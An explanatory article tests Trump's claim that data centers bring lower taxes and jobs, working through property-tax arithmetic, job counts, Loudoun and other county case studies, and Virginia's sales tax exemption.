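# Trump's "let Data Reign" post: do data centers bring lower taxes and jobs?

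## What Trump claimed and how it can be tested

Data centers are large buildings that hold thousands of computer servers. Companies have run them for decades, but the growth of artificial intelligence has set off a rush to build bigger ones across the United States, along with many local fights over whether the towns and counties that host them benefit. On Monday, August 31, 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media site, that communities that want "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" should "let Data Reign", ABC News reported in *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). He added that the only reason to refuse was a wish to end up "backwards and poor".

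The midterm elections were nine weeks away, and Republicans in close races had spent weeks adjusting their positions on data centers, according to Axios' *Let data reign*. The party's Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue could cost it a seat in Ohio. Local officials in more than a dozen cities and towns faced recall elections because residents were angry about approved projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026). In one of those elections, held the day after the post, a small Missouri town removed a city council member who had backed a tax break for a data center.

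Most Americans do not want a data center nearby. The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) reported a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% opposed AI data centers in their area, including 48% who opposed them strongly. An Annenberg survey that Axios cited in the week of the post found 61% opposition overall and 54% among Republicans. These polls are not evidence for or against Trump's claim, because people who have never lived near a data center can easily be mistaken, in either direction, about what it does to a tax bill.

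### Trump's other statements and the evidence behind them

Trump had been making the same case all summer, but his versions differ in ways that affect how to test it. On July 14 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blocked construction of new large data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect its environment and power grid. It was the first statewide moratorium of its kind, according to Izaguirre (2026). The next day, *Trump knocks Hochul’s data center moratorium* (Reisman, 2026) reported Trump's response that the taxes and jobs "amount to LIQUID GOLD!" Newsquawk's *US President Trump says New York should change data center policy immediately* has the full post, in which he promised host states "Lower Taxes and Record Setting Jobs". He also set the condition that the companies "must pay for their own Water and Power", with anything left over going back to the state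 and the community. So a town whose residents end up paying for the companies' power or water has not received what Trump described.

In a speech at the Environmental Protection Agency on July 23, he went further, predicting that data centers would send spare electricity to the grid and that "the rates are going to go down", according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). The administration aims to achieve this through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay for their own power.

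In August Trump shifted his emphasis to money. He told Punchbowl News in an interview released on August 7 that Texas was making a mistake by pausing approvals, because when a community wants a data center "a lot of money is going to come into that community". The Texas Tribune (2026) quoted him as saying the industry could be "bigger than oil". On August 19 he told technology and cryptocurrency executives at the White House that "the jobs are enormous" and the taxes paid "just enormous". *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) contrasts these remarks with the much warier language of candidates in both parties. A company's large tax payment lowers its neighbors' tax bills only if local officials choose to pass the money on.

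Trump made a more careful claim than the post's in remarks carried by the Washington Examiner's *Trump says it’s ‘OK with me’ if Republicans disagree with him*. He said a data center means jobs, money and lower taxes "if you pick the right location", and that not every location is perfect for it. That claim is much easier to defend, because one good example would support it. The August 31 post has no such qualifier and addresses "communities throughout the U.S.A."

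The White House offered very little evidence for these claims. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business on July 31 that data centers "create so many jobs" and bring in high earners who buy houses. He cited no figures, studies or towns in the remarks Common Dreams quoted. When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about the post on the day it appeared, he talked about electricity. He said companies have to build power plants along with their data centers, and guessed that 99% of the backlash came from places where a data center means higher utility bills. He cited no tax rate, job count or study in his reported remarks.

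### Gavin Baker's stronger version

The technology investor Gavin Baker made a fuller argument on X that week, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to spread it. According to Axios's summary, Baker argues that data centers can pay local governments enormous property taxes, possibly more than states lose through the sales tax exemptions that critics attack. He also says that the construction boom creates work for electricians, plumbers, welders and other trades, and that struggling towns can share in the wealth. His example is Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property tax base. On power, he relies on large-load tariffs, special electricity terms meant to make very large customers pay for the plants and lines built for them. On water, he points to closed-loop cooling and recycled water and would require them in new projects.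 On the environment, he expects natural gas, renewables and batteries to meet demand now and solar power with storage to take over later.

This is a better claim than the president's because it has a mechanism, a place and some conditions. Baker was less careful on a podcast with the venture capital firm a16z. According to *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker*, a Chinese-language account by 龙, he said that a small town's tax revenue grows tenfold when a data center arrives and that worries about water are entirely exaggerated, even though he wants to make water-saving equipment compulsory. He also cited Loudoun County, Virginia, as having both the country's highest income per head and its densest cluster of data centers. Loudoun is a suburb of Washington, D.C., full of well-paid commuters, so its income is weak evidence of what data centers did for it, and its tax record is much better evidence.

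Another difficulty with Baker's comparison of property taxes with sales tax exemptions is that the property tax goes mostly to counties, cities and school districts, while the sales tax that data centers avoid would go mostly to the state. A county can therefore gain revenue while its state loses it, and the people who bear the loss may live far from the data center.

There is also a national argument for data centers. AI-related computing investment reached about 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026). That supports the view that the industry is propping up the economy, but it is weak support for a promise made to host communities, since much of the money buys chips and equipment from elsewhere.

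### How a data center can lower a household's property tax

The tax promise works, where it works, through simple arithmetic. A local government decides how much it needs to raise from property tax in a year. That sum is the levy. The total value of the property it can tax is the tax base. Dividing one by the other gives the tax rate, which officials usually quote per $100 of taxable value:

tax rate = levy ÷ tax base

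A hypothetical town has a levy of $50 million and a tax base of $5 billion, so its rate is $1.00 per $100 and the owner of a $300,000 home pays $3,000. If a company builds a data center with a taxable value of $2 billion and the levy stays at $50 million, the town spreads the levy over $7 billion of property. The rate drops to about 71 cents, and the homeowner pays about $2,143. That is a 29% cut, which could fairly be called "far lower taxes."

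Many companies negotiate an abatement, an agreement that excuses an owner from part or all of its local property tax for a set number of years. If 85% of the data center's value is abated, only $300 million is added to the tax base, and the homeowner's bill falls by $170 a year, to about $2,830.

| Case | Levy | Taxable base | Rate per $100 | Bill on a $300,000 home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $50 million | $5.0 billion | $1.00 | $3,000 |
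| Data center pays in full, levy unchanged | $50 million | $7.0 billion | $0.71 | $2,143 |
| 85% abatement, levy unchanged | $50 million | $5.3 billion | $0.94 | $2,830 |
| Data center pays in full, town keeps the rate | $70 million | $7.0 billion | $1.00 | $3,000 |
| Levy unchanged, servers have lost most of their value | $50 million | $5.8 billion | $0.86 | $2,586 |

In the fourth row, the town collects $20 million more each year and spends it. Residents may get a new school or better-paid police officers, and may well prefer that to a tax cut, but their tax bills stay the same. This outcome could be consistent with a claim about prosperity, but not with one about lower taxes.

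The size of the existing tax base matters as much as the generosity of any tax break. If the total levy stays fixed, everyone else's bills fall by a percentage equal to the data center's share of the new tax base. A $2 billion data center would cut bills by about 4% in a county with $50 billion of other property, and by 80% in a village with $500 million. The largest cuts will therefore nearly always be in small places, and they are a poor guide to what a large county can expect.

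Companies that receive an abatement sometimes make a payment in lieu of taxes, a negotiated sum that replaces the property tax they have avoided. If the company in the 85% case also paid the town $5 million a year, and the town used all of it to reduce the levy, the homeowner's bill would fall to about $2,547. Judging a deal therefore requires knowing both the percentage abated and the size of the payment. *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, advises cities that have to grant abatements to cap them at 50% and limit them to about three years.

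The last row of the table deals with a problem that an ordinary factory or warehouse poses less sharply. Much of a data center's value sits in its servers, and servers age fast. The row assumes that they made up $1.5 billion of the original $2 billion and have since lost four fifths of their value. The homeowner's bill has crept back up to $2,586. New servers would restore the base, and operators do buy them: the climate and energy news site Heatmap warns that many tenants of data centers will have to go through several expensive rounds of chip purchases within a single lease. But the timing is up to the company. A town that had kept its rate and got used to spending $70 million would be in a worse position during the trough, because raising that sum from a $5.8 billion base would take a bill of about $3,621, well above where the homeowner started. (Some states do not tax business equipment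 as property at all. There the swings disappear, along with most of the gain.)

A homeowner's tax bill can rise even when the tax rate falls, because home values may rise faster. If the town cuts its rate from $1.00 to 90 cents per $100 of assessed value while the assessment on the $300,000 home rises to $360,000, the owner's bill goes from $3,000 to $3,240. Trump promises "lower taxes" without specifying whether he means the rate or the bill. Most households would presumably judge the promise by the bill, but the rate is still worth reporting because it separates the local government's decisions from changes in the housing market.

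### State taxes, and the power and water bills

State tax breaks mostly involve a different tax, the sales tax. An exemption lets data centers buy servers and other equipment without paying it, and because operators keep replacing servers, the state gives up revenue again with each round of purchases. Forty states offer some kind of tax break for data centers, usually for 10 to 30 years, according to Tech Brew's *The data center pitch vs. the numbers*.

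Not everyone considers such an exemption a subsidy. Michel (2026) argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a generally available exemption for business inputs moves the tax code toward neutrality. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should fall on final consumers, and that taxing a server and then the service it helps produce taxes the same value twice. This is a good argument for exempting every company's equipment, but a weaker one for an exemption that only data centers can use.

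Tech Brew concluded that the record so far "mostly" fails to support Trump's promises. Its main evidence on taxes was the sales tax that Virginia gives up, which affects the state budget. A homeowner in a host county can still pay less property tax while the state loses money, and Tech Brew acknowledged that a few regions have lower property tax rates because of data centers. The local and state effects therefore need to be assessed separately before they are combined.

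Higher utility bills can offset a household's tax saving. If the data center's demand for electricity raised power bills by $15 a month, or $180 a year, the homeowner in the town that taxes the data center in full would still be $677 ahead. With the 85% abatement, the same homeowner would be $10 behind. A family in the next county that buys power from the same utility would pay the extra $180 and get no tax relief. Renters would also pay the higher power bill, and would benefit from the property tax saving only if their landlord shared it. But if a data center pays more than it costs to serve, it helps cover the fixed costs of the grid and other customers' bills can fall, which is roughly what Trump predicted in July. The effect on water similarly depends on who pays for the new pipes and treatment plants, and on whether there is enough water.

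### Which jobs, and for whom

"Jobs all over the place" covers several kinds of work, of which construction is the most visible. According to Tech Brew, building a data center can take thousands of workers over about three years, while running one usually takes a few dozen permanent workers. State laws reflect this difference. The minimum number of jobs a project must create to qualify for a tax break ranges from five to 100.

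Construction jobs matter even though they are temporary. A thousand workers on a site for three years provide 3,000 job-years of work, which a permanent staff of 100 would take 30 years to match. An electrician who can move from one site to the next can make a career of the boom, and this looks like the strongest part of Baker's argument about jobs. The benefit to the host town depends on where the electrician lives. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* notes that workers who travel the country from project to project often fill the best-paid construction roles, and that the security, landscaping and cleaning jobs in a finished data center pay less and may go to subcontractors' staff. A headcount alone doesn't show where workers live, what they earn or who employs them.

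Some job claims also include indirect and induced jobs, which analysts estimate rather than count. Indirect jobs arise at suppliers, such as the firm that services the cooling equipment, and induced jobs arise when workers spend their wages in local shops and restaurants. Analysts estimate both by applying a multiplier to the direct jobs or to the money spent. With a multiplier of three, a press release can report 100 permanent jobs as 300. The extra 200 may well exist, but the figure depends on assumptions about how much of the spending stays in the area, and a data center's largest purchase, its servers, almost always comes from elsewhere. When a report gives a large total for "jobs supported", it is worth checking how many are direct jobs.

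### Why before and after is not enough

To measure a data center's effect on a county's jobs and taxes, we need to compare them with what they would have been without it. Comparing the county before the data center came and a few years later can be badly misleading, because the county would have changed anyway. Companies choose sites for their cheap power, available land and good network connections, and some of those places were already growing. For example, a county with 40,000 jobs that grows by 2% a year will add about 4,160 jobs in five years without a data center. If one opens and the county adds 4,400 jobs, only about 240 of them are due to the data center, but a before-and-after comparison would count all 4,400.

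The error can also hide a benefit. If rising wages and pension costs push up the levy in the town with the $50 million levy by 4% a year, it reaches $70 million in less than nine years. The homeowner's bill would then be $3,000 with a fully taxed data center that holds its value, and $4,200 without the data center. Because the bill was also $3,000 at the start, residents could reasonably complain that the promised tax cut never came.

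Nobody can observe what would have happened in a town if its data center had not been built, so researchers compare counties that have data centers with similar counties that don't, or that got theirs later. The more alike the counties are, the more the result can be trusted. A single town's tax records show exactly what a company paid and what officials did with the money, but one town is poor evidence of whether jobs would have appeared anyway.

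The effect of a tax break depends on whether the company would have built in the town without it, which is the question the two sides argue about most. If the company in the example would have built there anyway, the 85% abatement costs the homeowner $687 a year, because the bill is $2,830 instead of $2,143. If the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the abatement saves the homeowner $170 a year. The contract, the building and the tax records look the same in both cases, so they can't show which one applies.

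## Loudoun County, Virginia: a county where the tax rate fell

The best large-scale evidence for "far lower taxes" comes from Loudoun County, the Virginia suburb that Gavin Baker cited for its high incomes. Its real property tax rate, which applies to homes, land and commercial buildings, fell 30% between 2016 and 2025, from $1.145 to $0.805 per $100 of assessed value. Over the same years, the county's tax revenue from data centers rose sharply. The National Taxpayers Union's *Data Centers*, an essay from a group that campaigns for lower taxes, presents the county as proof that the industry can bring property taxes down for everyone. The rate did fall, but the effect on the average homeowner's bill is more complicated.

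### What the data centers pay

Loudoun collects two main taxes from a data center. It taxes the building and land at the same real property rate as a house. The servers and other equipment fall under the personal property tax, which Virginia counties levy on movable things such as cars and business machinery. That rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, more than five times the real property rate.

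The county's income from data centers has roughly tripled since 2020, although the published figures count slightly different things. For fiscal 2018, Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* gives only the tax on business computer equipment, which brought in $40 million more than the county had budgeted. The 2020 figures come from a county staff presentation, as reported by the technology trade group NetChoice. The Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?* gives the 2022 estimate, and the television station WUSA9 took the 2023 figure from the county budget. A Minnesota House of Representatives handout quotes the 2024 figure from Virginia's legislative auditors. WTOP's *Prince William County’s data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%* gives the county's estimate for fiscal 2025, and Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*,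 gives the forecast for the current year.

| Year | Data center revenue | Part from computer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 | not given | $195 million (all businesses) |
| Fiscal 2020 | over $420 million | about $330 million |
| 2022 | about $663 million | not given |
| Fiscal 2023 (budget) | not given | $576 million |
| 2024 | $733 million | not given |
| Fiscal 2025 | about $895 million | not given |
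| Fiscal 2027 (forecast) | $1.3 billion | not given |

(Loudoun's fiscal year runs from July to June, so fiscal 2027 began in July 2026.)

In 2020 equipment accounted for nearly four fifths of the total. Its share has probably dropped since, because the buildings have become so valuable. Data center real estate in the county was worth $41 billion by early 2025, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. At $0.805 per $100, that yields about $330 million a year. The rest of the $895 million for fiscal 2025, a little under two thirds, would still come from equipment, which ages fast.

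Published estimates of the data centers' share of county revenue run from 38% to 95%, mostly because they divide by different totals. Data centers supply 38% of the general fund, which pays for most county services and takes in state aid and fees as well as local taxes. They supply nearly half of property tax revenue, according to county data in the Columbia Gorge News, a Pacific Northwest newspaper. *FY 2027 Budget*, a set of slides from a local group called the Loudoun Coalition, puts them at 45% of all local taxes this year. NetChoice's *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026) gets 95% by comparing data center revenue with the county's operating budget, which excludes the schools. The schools cost Loudoun nearly twice as much as everything else it runs. The National Taxpayers Union overstates the share when it writes that data centers generate nearly half of the county's "revenue",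 because that figure applies only to property tax revenue.

### What happened to the average bill

Homes in Loudoun have gained so much value that the rate is a poor guide to what their owners pay. The county's figures for the last three tax years show the two moving separately. (The home values here are simply the bill divided by the rate.)

| Tax year | Rate per $100 | Average homeowner's bill | Implied home value |
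|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.865 | $6,337 | $733,000 |
| 2025 | $0.805 | $6,280 | $780,000 |
| 2026 | $0.805 | about $6,420 | $798,000 |

When County Administrator Tim Hemstreet proposed the six-cent cut for 2025, he said his budget contained the most significant rate decreases in at least a decade, and he credited them largely to data centers. His staff calculated that the average homeowner's bill would stay the same at a rate of $0.815, known as the equalized rate. About five of the six cents therefore offset the rise in home values, and the remaining cent saved the average homeowner $57 a year.

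The Board of Supervisors held the rate for 2026, and county officials expect the average bill to rise by about $141, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. The hold ended a run of annual cuts. A tech-funded think tank's analysis, which the Royal Examiner covered, had described the rate as falling every year for a decade. Over the two years the average bill has gone up by $84, or 1.3%, which is a small cut after inflation.

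The average homeowner almost certainly pays more dollars in property tax now than in 2016, despite the 30% cut in the rate. A cut of that size lowers a homeowner's bill only if the home has gained less than 42% in value. Taxable residential property rose in value by 17%, 10%, 7% and 8% in the four years to 2025, according to county figures in the Loudoun Coalition's slides, which compounds to 49%. Some of that growth came from new houses, but the figure also leaves out any change in value between 2016 and 2021.

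Car owners have done better than homeowners. The county cut the tax rate on vehicles from $4.15 to $3.09 per $100 for 2026, with a further drop to $2.94 planned for 2027, and abolished a $25 license fee. The 2026 cut saves the owner of a $30,000 car about $318, more than enough to offset the $141 tax increase on the average house. Unlike a lower real property rate, it also directly benefits renters who own cars.

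### How much of the cut came from data centers

Even without data centers, rising home values would have let Loudoun lower its tax rate, because the same rate raises more money when houses are worth more. Between 2021 and 2026, the value of residential property rose by about 52%, while commercial and industrial property grew to three and a half times its earlier value. The total value of taxable real estate doubled. Commercial property must therefore have supplied roughly three fifths of the growth, and data centers were most of it. This estimate leaves out data center equipment, which brings in more tax revenue than the buildings do.

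A more useful comparison is with the tax bill homeowners would have faced without the data centers. The Loudoun Chamber's *Talking Points* estimated that they would have paid an extra $1,500 to $2,000 a year in real and personal property taxes, at a time when the industry was paying a little over $500 million. In the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*, Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, said data centers save the average homeowner about $3,800 a year. NetChoice's figure is $5,800, and adding that much would nearly double the bill.

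NetChoice is a lobby group, but its number has some basis in the county's budget. One cent on the real property rate raised $17.3 million in the fiscal 2026 budget, so the county's real estate tax base was about $173 billion. Without the $41 billion of data centers, the base would have been $132 billion, and replacing $895 million a year from it would have required another 68 cents on the rate. That would have added about $5,300 a year to the tax on the average home.

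The weak point is the assumption that Loudoun would have spent just as much without data centers. According to the Loudoun Coalition, spending by county departments has grown by an average of 10% a year since fiscal 2023, up from 8% in the five years before. The latest budget adds 188 positions, gives general county employees a 4.25% merit raise, and increases school funding by $105 million. Supervisors would probably not have done all this if it meant sending out tax bills of more than $11,000. Without data centers, Loudoun would probably have had higher taxes and more limited services, and some of its land would have gone to other businesses that also pay tax.

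Residents have received much of the benefit from data centers as public services. In the year it cut the tax rate by six cents, the county raised its transfer to the schools by $123.4 million. Paying for that increase from the real property tax alone would have added about seven cents to the rate, or about $550 to the average bill. Instead, the average bill fell by $57.

Two nearby counties provide a partial check, and both have higher tax rates than Loudoun. The 2026 real property tax on a $600,000 home is $4,830 in Loudoun, $5,190 in neighboring Prince William County, and $6,318 in Arlington, a small, dense county next to Washington. Arlington raised its rate from $1.033 to $1.053 this year, according to the county's *FY 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026). Despite the lower rate, Loudoun's average homeowner pays about $1,300 a year more than Prince William's, because Loudoun's houses cost more.

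The National Taxpayers Union overstates its case when it says Loudoun has the lowest rate in Virginia. Louisa County, a rural county in central Virginia, charges $0.72 and has only begun to receive data center revenue. A county can also have a low rate because it provides fewer services.

### Why it worked in Loudoun

Loudoun's advantage began in neighboring Fairfax County. Network executives planned an exchange point there in 1992 where internet companies could pass traffic to one another, and by some estimates about half the world's internet data once went through it, City Journal reported. America Online, then the best-known consumer internet company, moved to Loudoun in 1996. When the dot-com boom collapsed, the county had empty buildings, plenty of land and power, and a lot of unused fiber-optic cable. Rizer flew around the country offering these to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft,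 and the county shortened its approvals to six months, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*. By 2016 Loudoun had the world's largest concentration of data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption also helped attract them, though the state gave up revenue.

Loudoun's high tax on equipment turned that lead into revenue. A company that installs $100 million of new servers owes the county $4.15 million a year while they keep their full value, compared with $805,000 a year for a building of the same value. The Olney Enterprise concluded that revenue on Loudoun's scale is possible only where local taxes apply to the value of the equipment. A county that has to exempt servers, or that waives the tax to attract a project, could host an equally large campus and collect a fraction of the revenue.

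Data centers also ask for very little in return. County officials estimate that they receive about $26 in tax for every $1 they spend on services to the industry, and the buildings occupy about 4% of the county's commercial land. Schools are the main reason. New houses bring children, and the school system will cost Loudoun $2.1 billion this year. The chamber counted only 4,000 people working directly for data centers in 2021, which comes to about $125,000 in local tax for each worker. The same fact that makes data centers a weak source of permanent jobs makes them an excellent source of tax revenue. (The $26 ratio covers only the county's own spending, so it leaves out anything that residents pay through their power bills.)

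It took all of these together, on a very large scale. Even $2 billion of new real estate would have expanded the county's 2025 tax base by little more than 1%.

### Living with the dependence

Tax revenue from servers is hard to predict. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reported that the county overestimated its revenue one year because companies were slow to upgrade their equipment, mainly due to problems with the power grid, and underestimated it the next. The county's assistant finance director, Caleb Weitz, attributed an earlier shortfall to pandemic "noise" and changes in the industry, according to *Loudoun’s Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*, a post on the Virginia policy blog Bacon's Rebellion. Some companies had finished buildings but had not filled them with servers. The county collects real property tax on such a building, but none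 of the more lucrative equipment tax until the servers are installed.

In 2023 the supervisors set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund, meant to hold 10% of a year's data center taxes in reserve. It had $80 million by fiscal 2025, and Hemstreet proposed adding $47.7 million to complete it. The full fund would cover a bad forecast, but not a serious slump in revenue. The county's estimate for 2018 was off by 26%, though the error was in the county's favor. If revenue came in a quarter below the current $1.3 billion forecast, the shortfall would be $325 million, about two and a half times the fund. Covering it through the real property tax alone would add about 17 cents to the rate, or about $1,300 a year to the average homeowner's bill.

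The county's dependence on data center taxes is still growing. By the Loudoun Coalition's count, data centers provide 69% of the new tax money in the fiscal 2027 budget and make up 71% of business property. The group says the supervisors unanimously supported a move to stop this rise and return to "home-owner led revenue growth", because they expect the building boom to end. Targets for spending growth fall to 5% a year, and "excess" data center taxes are to go toward construction projects that the county would otherwise borrow for. The six-year building plan now draws $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier, while borrowing has barely changed. Using the money for construction looks prudent, since a county can postpone a road or a library much more easily than it can stop paying teachers.

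For households, though, revenue growth led by homeowners means higher bills. The group wants no tax cuts for data centers and no further use of data center tax revenue to subsidize homeowners' real property tax. This year's $141 increase is an early effect of that policy. Loudoun has the strongest claim of any county to have lowered taxes through data centers, but it now plans to rely somewhat more on homeowners for revenue.

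### Whether other counties can repeat it

Prince William County, to Loudoun's south, has come closest. Potomac Local put the county's projected data center revenue for fiscal 2027 at $549.7 million, about 28% of its general fund tax revenue, up from $52 million in fiscal 2020.

Prince William County got there with a different tax policy. For years it attracted data centers by taxing computer equipment at only $1.25 per $100, according to its *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022). The effect of the lower rates was still visible in 2024, when the county collected $293.7 million from data centers, split almost equally between real estate and equipment, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Loudoun had relied mostly on equipment from the start. Prince William's supervisors have since raised the equipment rate from $3.70 to $4.15 and then to $4.50, which is higher than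 Loudoun's. Revenue has kept growing so far, although many of the companies had committed to their sites before the increases.

Prince William County followed the same pattern as Loudoun, with a noticeably lower tax rate, a nearly flat bill and a lot of new money for public services. In April 2026 its board cut the real estate rate by 4.5%, from $0.906 to $0.865. The average residential bill fell by $56, about 1%, according to the county's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. The new average is $5,114, according to the county's *FY2027 Budget* (2026). The same budget added $22.45 in stormwater and waste fees for a single-family home, so its owner saves about $34 overall. Schools received an extra $123.5 million. A year earlier, the board had been about to raise taxes on both homeowners and data centers, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors near final approval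 for tax hike on data centers* (2025).

Louisa County is at an earlier stage. On April 27 its supervisors cut the personal property rate, which covers cars, trucks, boats and manufactured homes, from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100. That saves the owner of a $20,000 pickup $72 a year. The supervisors left the real estate rate at $0.72 and scheduled a hearing on more relief for elderly and disabled residents facing rising real estate taxes.

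The supervisors expect much more. Toni Williams, who sits on the board's finance committee, said in The Central Virginian's *Defending data center development* that the current data center campuses could eventually pay the county more than its entire $186 million operating budget. His forecast depends on the state legislature leaving the rules alone. He also said that the county already has 60% of the cost of a new elementary school in the bank. He raised the question of electricity himself and answered, "That's not my problem", arguing that a neighboring county would take the data centers if Louisa refused them. This is logical for a county supervisor, and it shows how one county can benefit while the costs spread across the region.

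Chesterfield County, near Richmond, may do the same. Locke (2026), in *Chesterfield supervisors to consider how to allocate tax revenue*, reported in September that the board was preparing to vote on lowering the car tax as it decided how to use revenue from Google's data centers. All of these counties are in Virginia and can tax servers as personal property, so they show that Loudoun's method can spread within one state's tax system but are weaker evidence for communities elsewhere.

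Columbia County, Georgia, outside Augusta, has the most ambitious plan but has not yet carried it out. Google confirmed on December 2, 2026, that it would invest $17 billion in a campus there, with 450 full-time jobs when the work is complete, according to *Google confirms it will develop $17B data center near Augusta* (Hansen, 2026). The county manager, Scott Johnson, had already said that he expected property taxes to fall, and talked of using the money "to be able to eliminate property taxes", according to *Georgia data center to be one of largest in United States* (WSB-TV, 2026). But the chairman of the county commission, Doug Duncan, said the revenue will take "a couple of years" to arrive, according to *Why This County Is Fighting For A Data Center* (Stoll).

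These hopes are based on an estimate by the county's Economic Development Authority of a $12.1 billion net fiscal benefit for the county and its school district. That sum means little without the number of years it covers. Over 30 years, for example, the benefit would average about $400 million a year, or 2.4% of the full $17 billion investment. Google would have to keep refilling the buildings with new servers to produce anything like that. The estimate also doesn't show whether Google will pay the full tax. The authority owns the site, and Georgia's development authorities commonly use public ownership of land to arrange abatements.

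Effingham County, near Savannah, has such an arrangement. OpenAI plans a $20 billion data center there, and under the deal it will make payments in lieu of taxes, calculated at 32 mills, for 15 years, the Effingham Herald reported. (A mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of taxable value.) The deal also gives the school district $9 million up front, which the district plans to use to help cut its tax rate from 18.45 mills to 16.45. Georgia taxes a home on 40% of its market value, so the owner of a $300,000 house would save about $240 a year before any exemptions. That is a bigger cut than Loudoun's homeowners got in 2025, and it would come before the data center is running. But the up-front money lasts only three years, and after that the district will need the regular payments to keep the rate down.

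## Virginia's sales tax exemption: what a state gives up

In fiscal 2025, Loudoun County collected about $895 million in taxes from data centers. That year, Virginia's state government gave up well over $1 billion by exempting data center equipment across the state from sales tax. Loudoun's low tax rate therefore has a cost in the state budget. The size of that cost depends on how many of the data centers would have come to Virginia and paid the tax without the exemption.

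### How the exemption works

Virginia adopted the exemption in 2010 after losing a project to North Carolina, according to Cardinal News (2026). It covers servers, storage, network gear, cooling equipment and backup generators, whether the data center's operator or a tenant buys them. The sales tax would otherwise be about 6%, with 4.3 percentage points going to the state and the rest to local and regional governments.

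To qualify, an operator must sign an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's business recruitment agency, invest at least $150 million, and create at least 50 jobs that pay 150% of the average local wage. In economically distressed areas the minimum is $75 million and 10 jobs, but very few data centers have qualified that way, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). The report is by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programs for Virginia's legislature. Tenants of a colocation data center, such as a bank or a hospital company, can claim the exemption on the servers they install there.

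The law also covers replacements and upgrades. A company that fills a campus with $1 billion of servers saves about $60 million. Operators typically replace their servers about every five years, and if the new ones cost the same, the company saves another $60 million each time. Over 20 years, four rounds of purchases for the same campus would save it about $240 million. The exemption runs until 2035, and operators that meet higher investment and job targets can keep it until 2040 or 2050, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

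### What it costs each year

Virginia badly underestimated the cost. When legislators renewed the exemption in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a progressive think tank in Richmond. Later estimates ranged from $80 million to $100 million a year. Once the state required companies to report their savings in more detail, the estimates rose to between $412 million and $685 million, according to JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024).

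The savings that companies reported more than doubled in two years, from $929 million in fiscal 2023 to $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. The last two figures come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which warns that no state agency has independently checked them.

Other published figures for fiscal 2025 are lower, probably because they leave out some of the governments that share the tax. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the cost at about $1.6 billion. Subtracting the one percentage point that goes to cities and counties from the $1.94 billion gives almost exactly that. The state's own 4.3 points come to about $1.4 billion. Virginia Business reports that state finance staff expect a cost of $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027,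 presumably using an even narrower definition.

Companies saved $4.05 billion through the exemption over the five years to June 2025, according to JLARC's latest count, from November 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*). That averages $811.5 million a year, well below the current level. Those five years of savings still account for 60% of all the business incentives JLARC counted over a decade. Most of the money goes to a handful of companies. Of the 56 that claimed the exemption in fiscal 2025, most saved very little compared with the largest, and JLARC had earlier found that five companies received 82% of the savings.

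### What JLARC found

For its 2024 study, JLARC's staff conducted more than 250 interviews and analyzed the investment, employment and tax savings that companies reported. They also commissioned economists at the University of Virginia to estimate the industry's wider effects. The economists used IMPLAN, a common model for estimating indirect and induced jobs.

JLARC estimated that data centers support 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's gross domestic product, or just over 1% of the state's economy. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, cites these figures in support of the exemption. But they cover the whole industry, including data centers that would have come without a tax break, and 59,000 of the jobs depend on construction. Construction makes up only about a fifth of what companies invest. Equipment makes up 68%, and most of that money leaves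 Virginia because the state has no major server manufacturer. JLARC concluded that the industry would have to keep growing to maintain its current contribution to the economy.

JLARC estimated the effect of the exemption separately and compared it with the average Virginia incentive.

| Estimated effect | Data center exemption | Average incentive |
|---|---|---|
| State revenue returned per $1 | 48 cents | 41 cents |
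| Jobs added per $1 million | 84 | 58 |
| Income added per $1 million | $6 million | $5 million |
| State GDP added per $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |

JLARC rated these benefits "moderate" and said the exemption, like most incentives, does not pay for itself in state revenue. A state might still reasonably accept losing 52 cents from its budget in exchange for $10 of economic activity. A column in Cardinal News (2026) noted that the exemption produced more jobs per $1 million than any other type of incentive except grants, and more than four times as many as Virginia's other tax exemptions.

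The estimate of economic activity is probably too high. Models like IMPLAN usually assume that a new project doesn't take workers away from other projects. In Virginia, data centers made up nearly two thirds of the backlog of a contractor JLARC interviewed, so some of the electricians and pipefitters on those projects would surely have been building something else. The model also leaves out health and environmental costs and the higher power bills that JLARC expects from growing demand.

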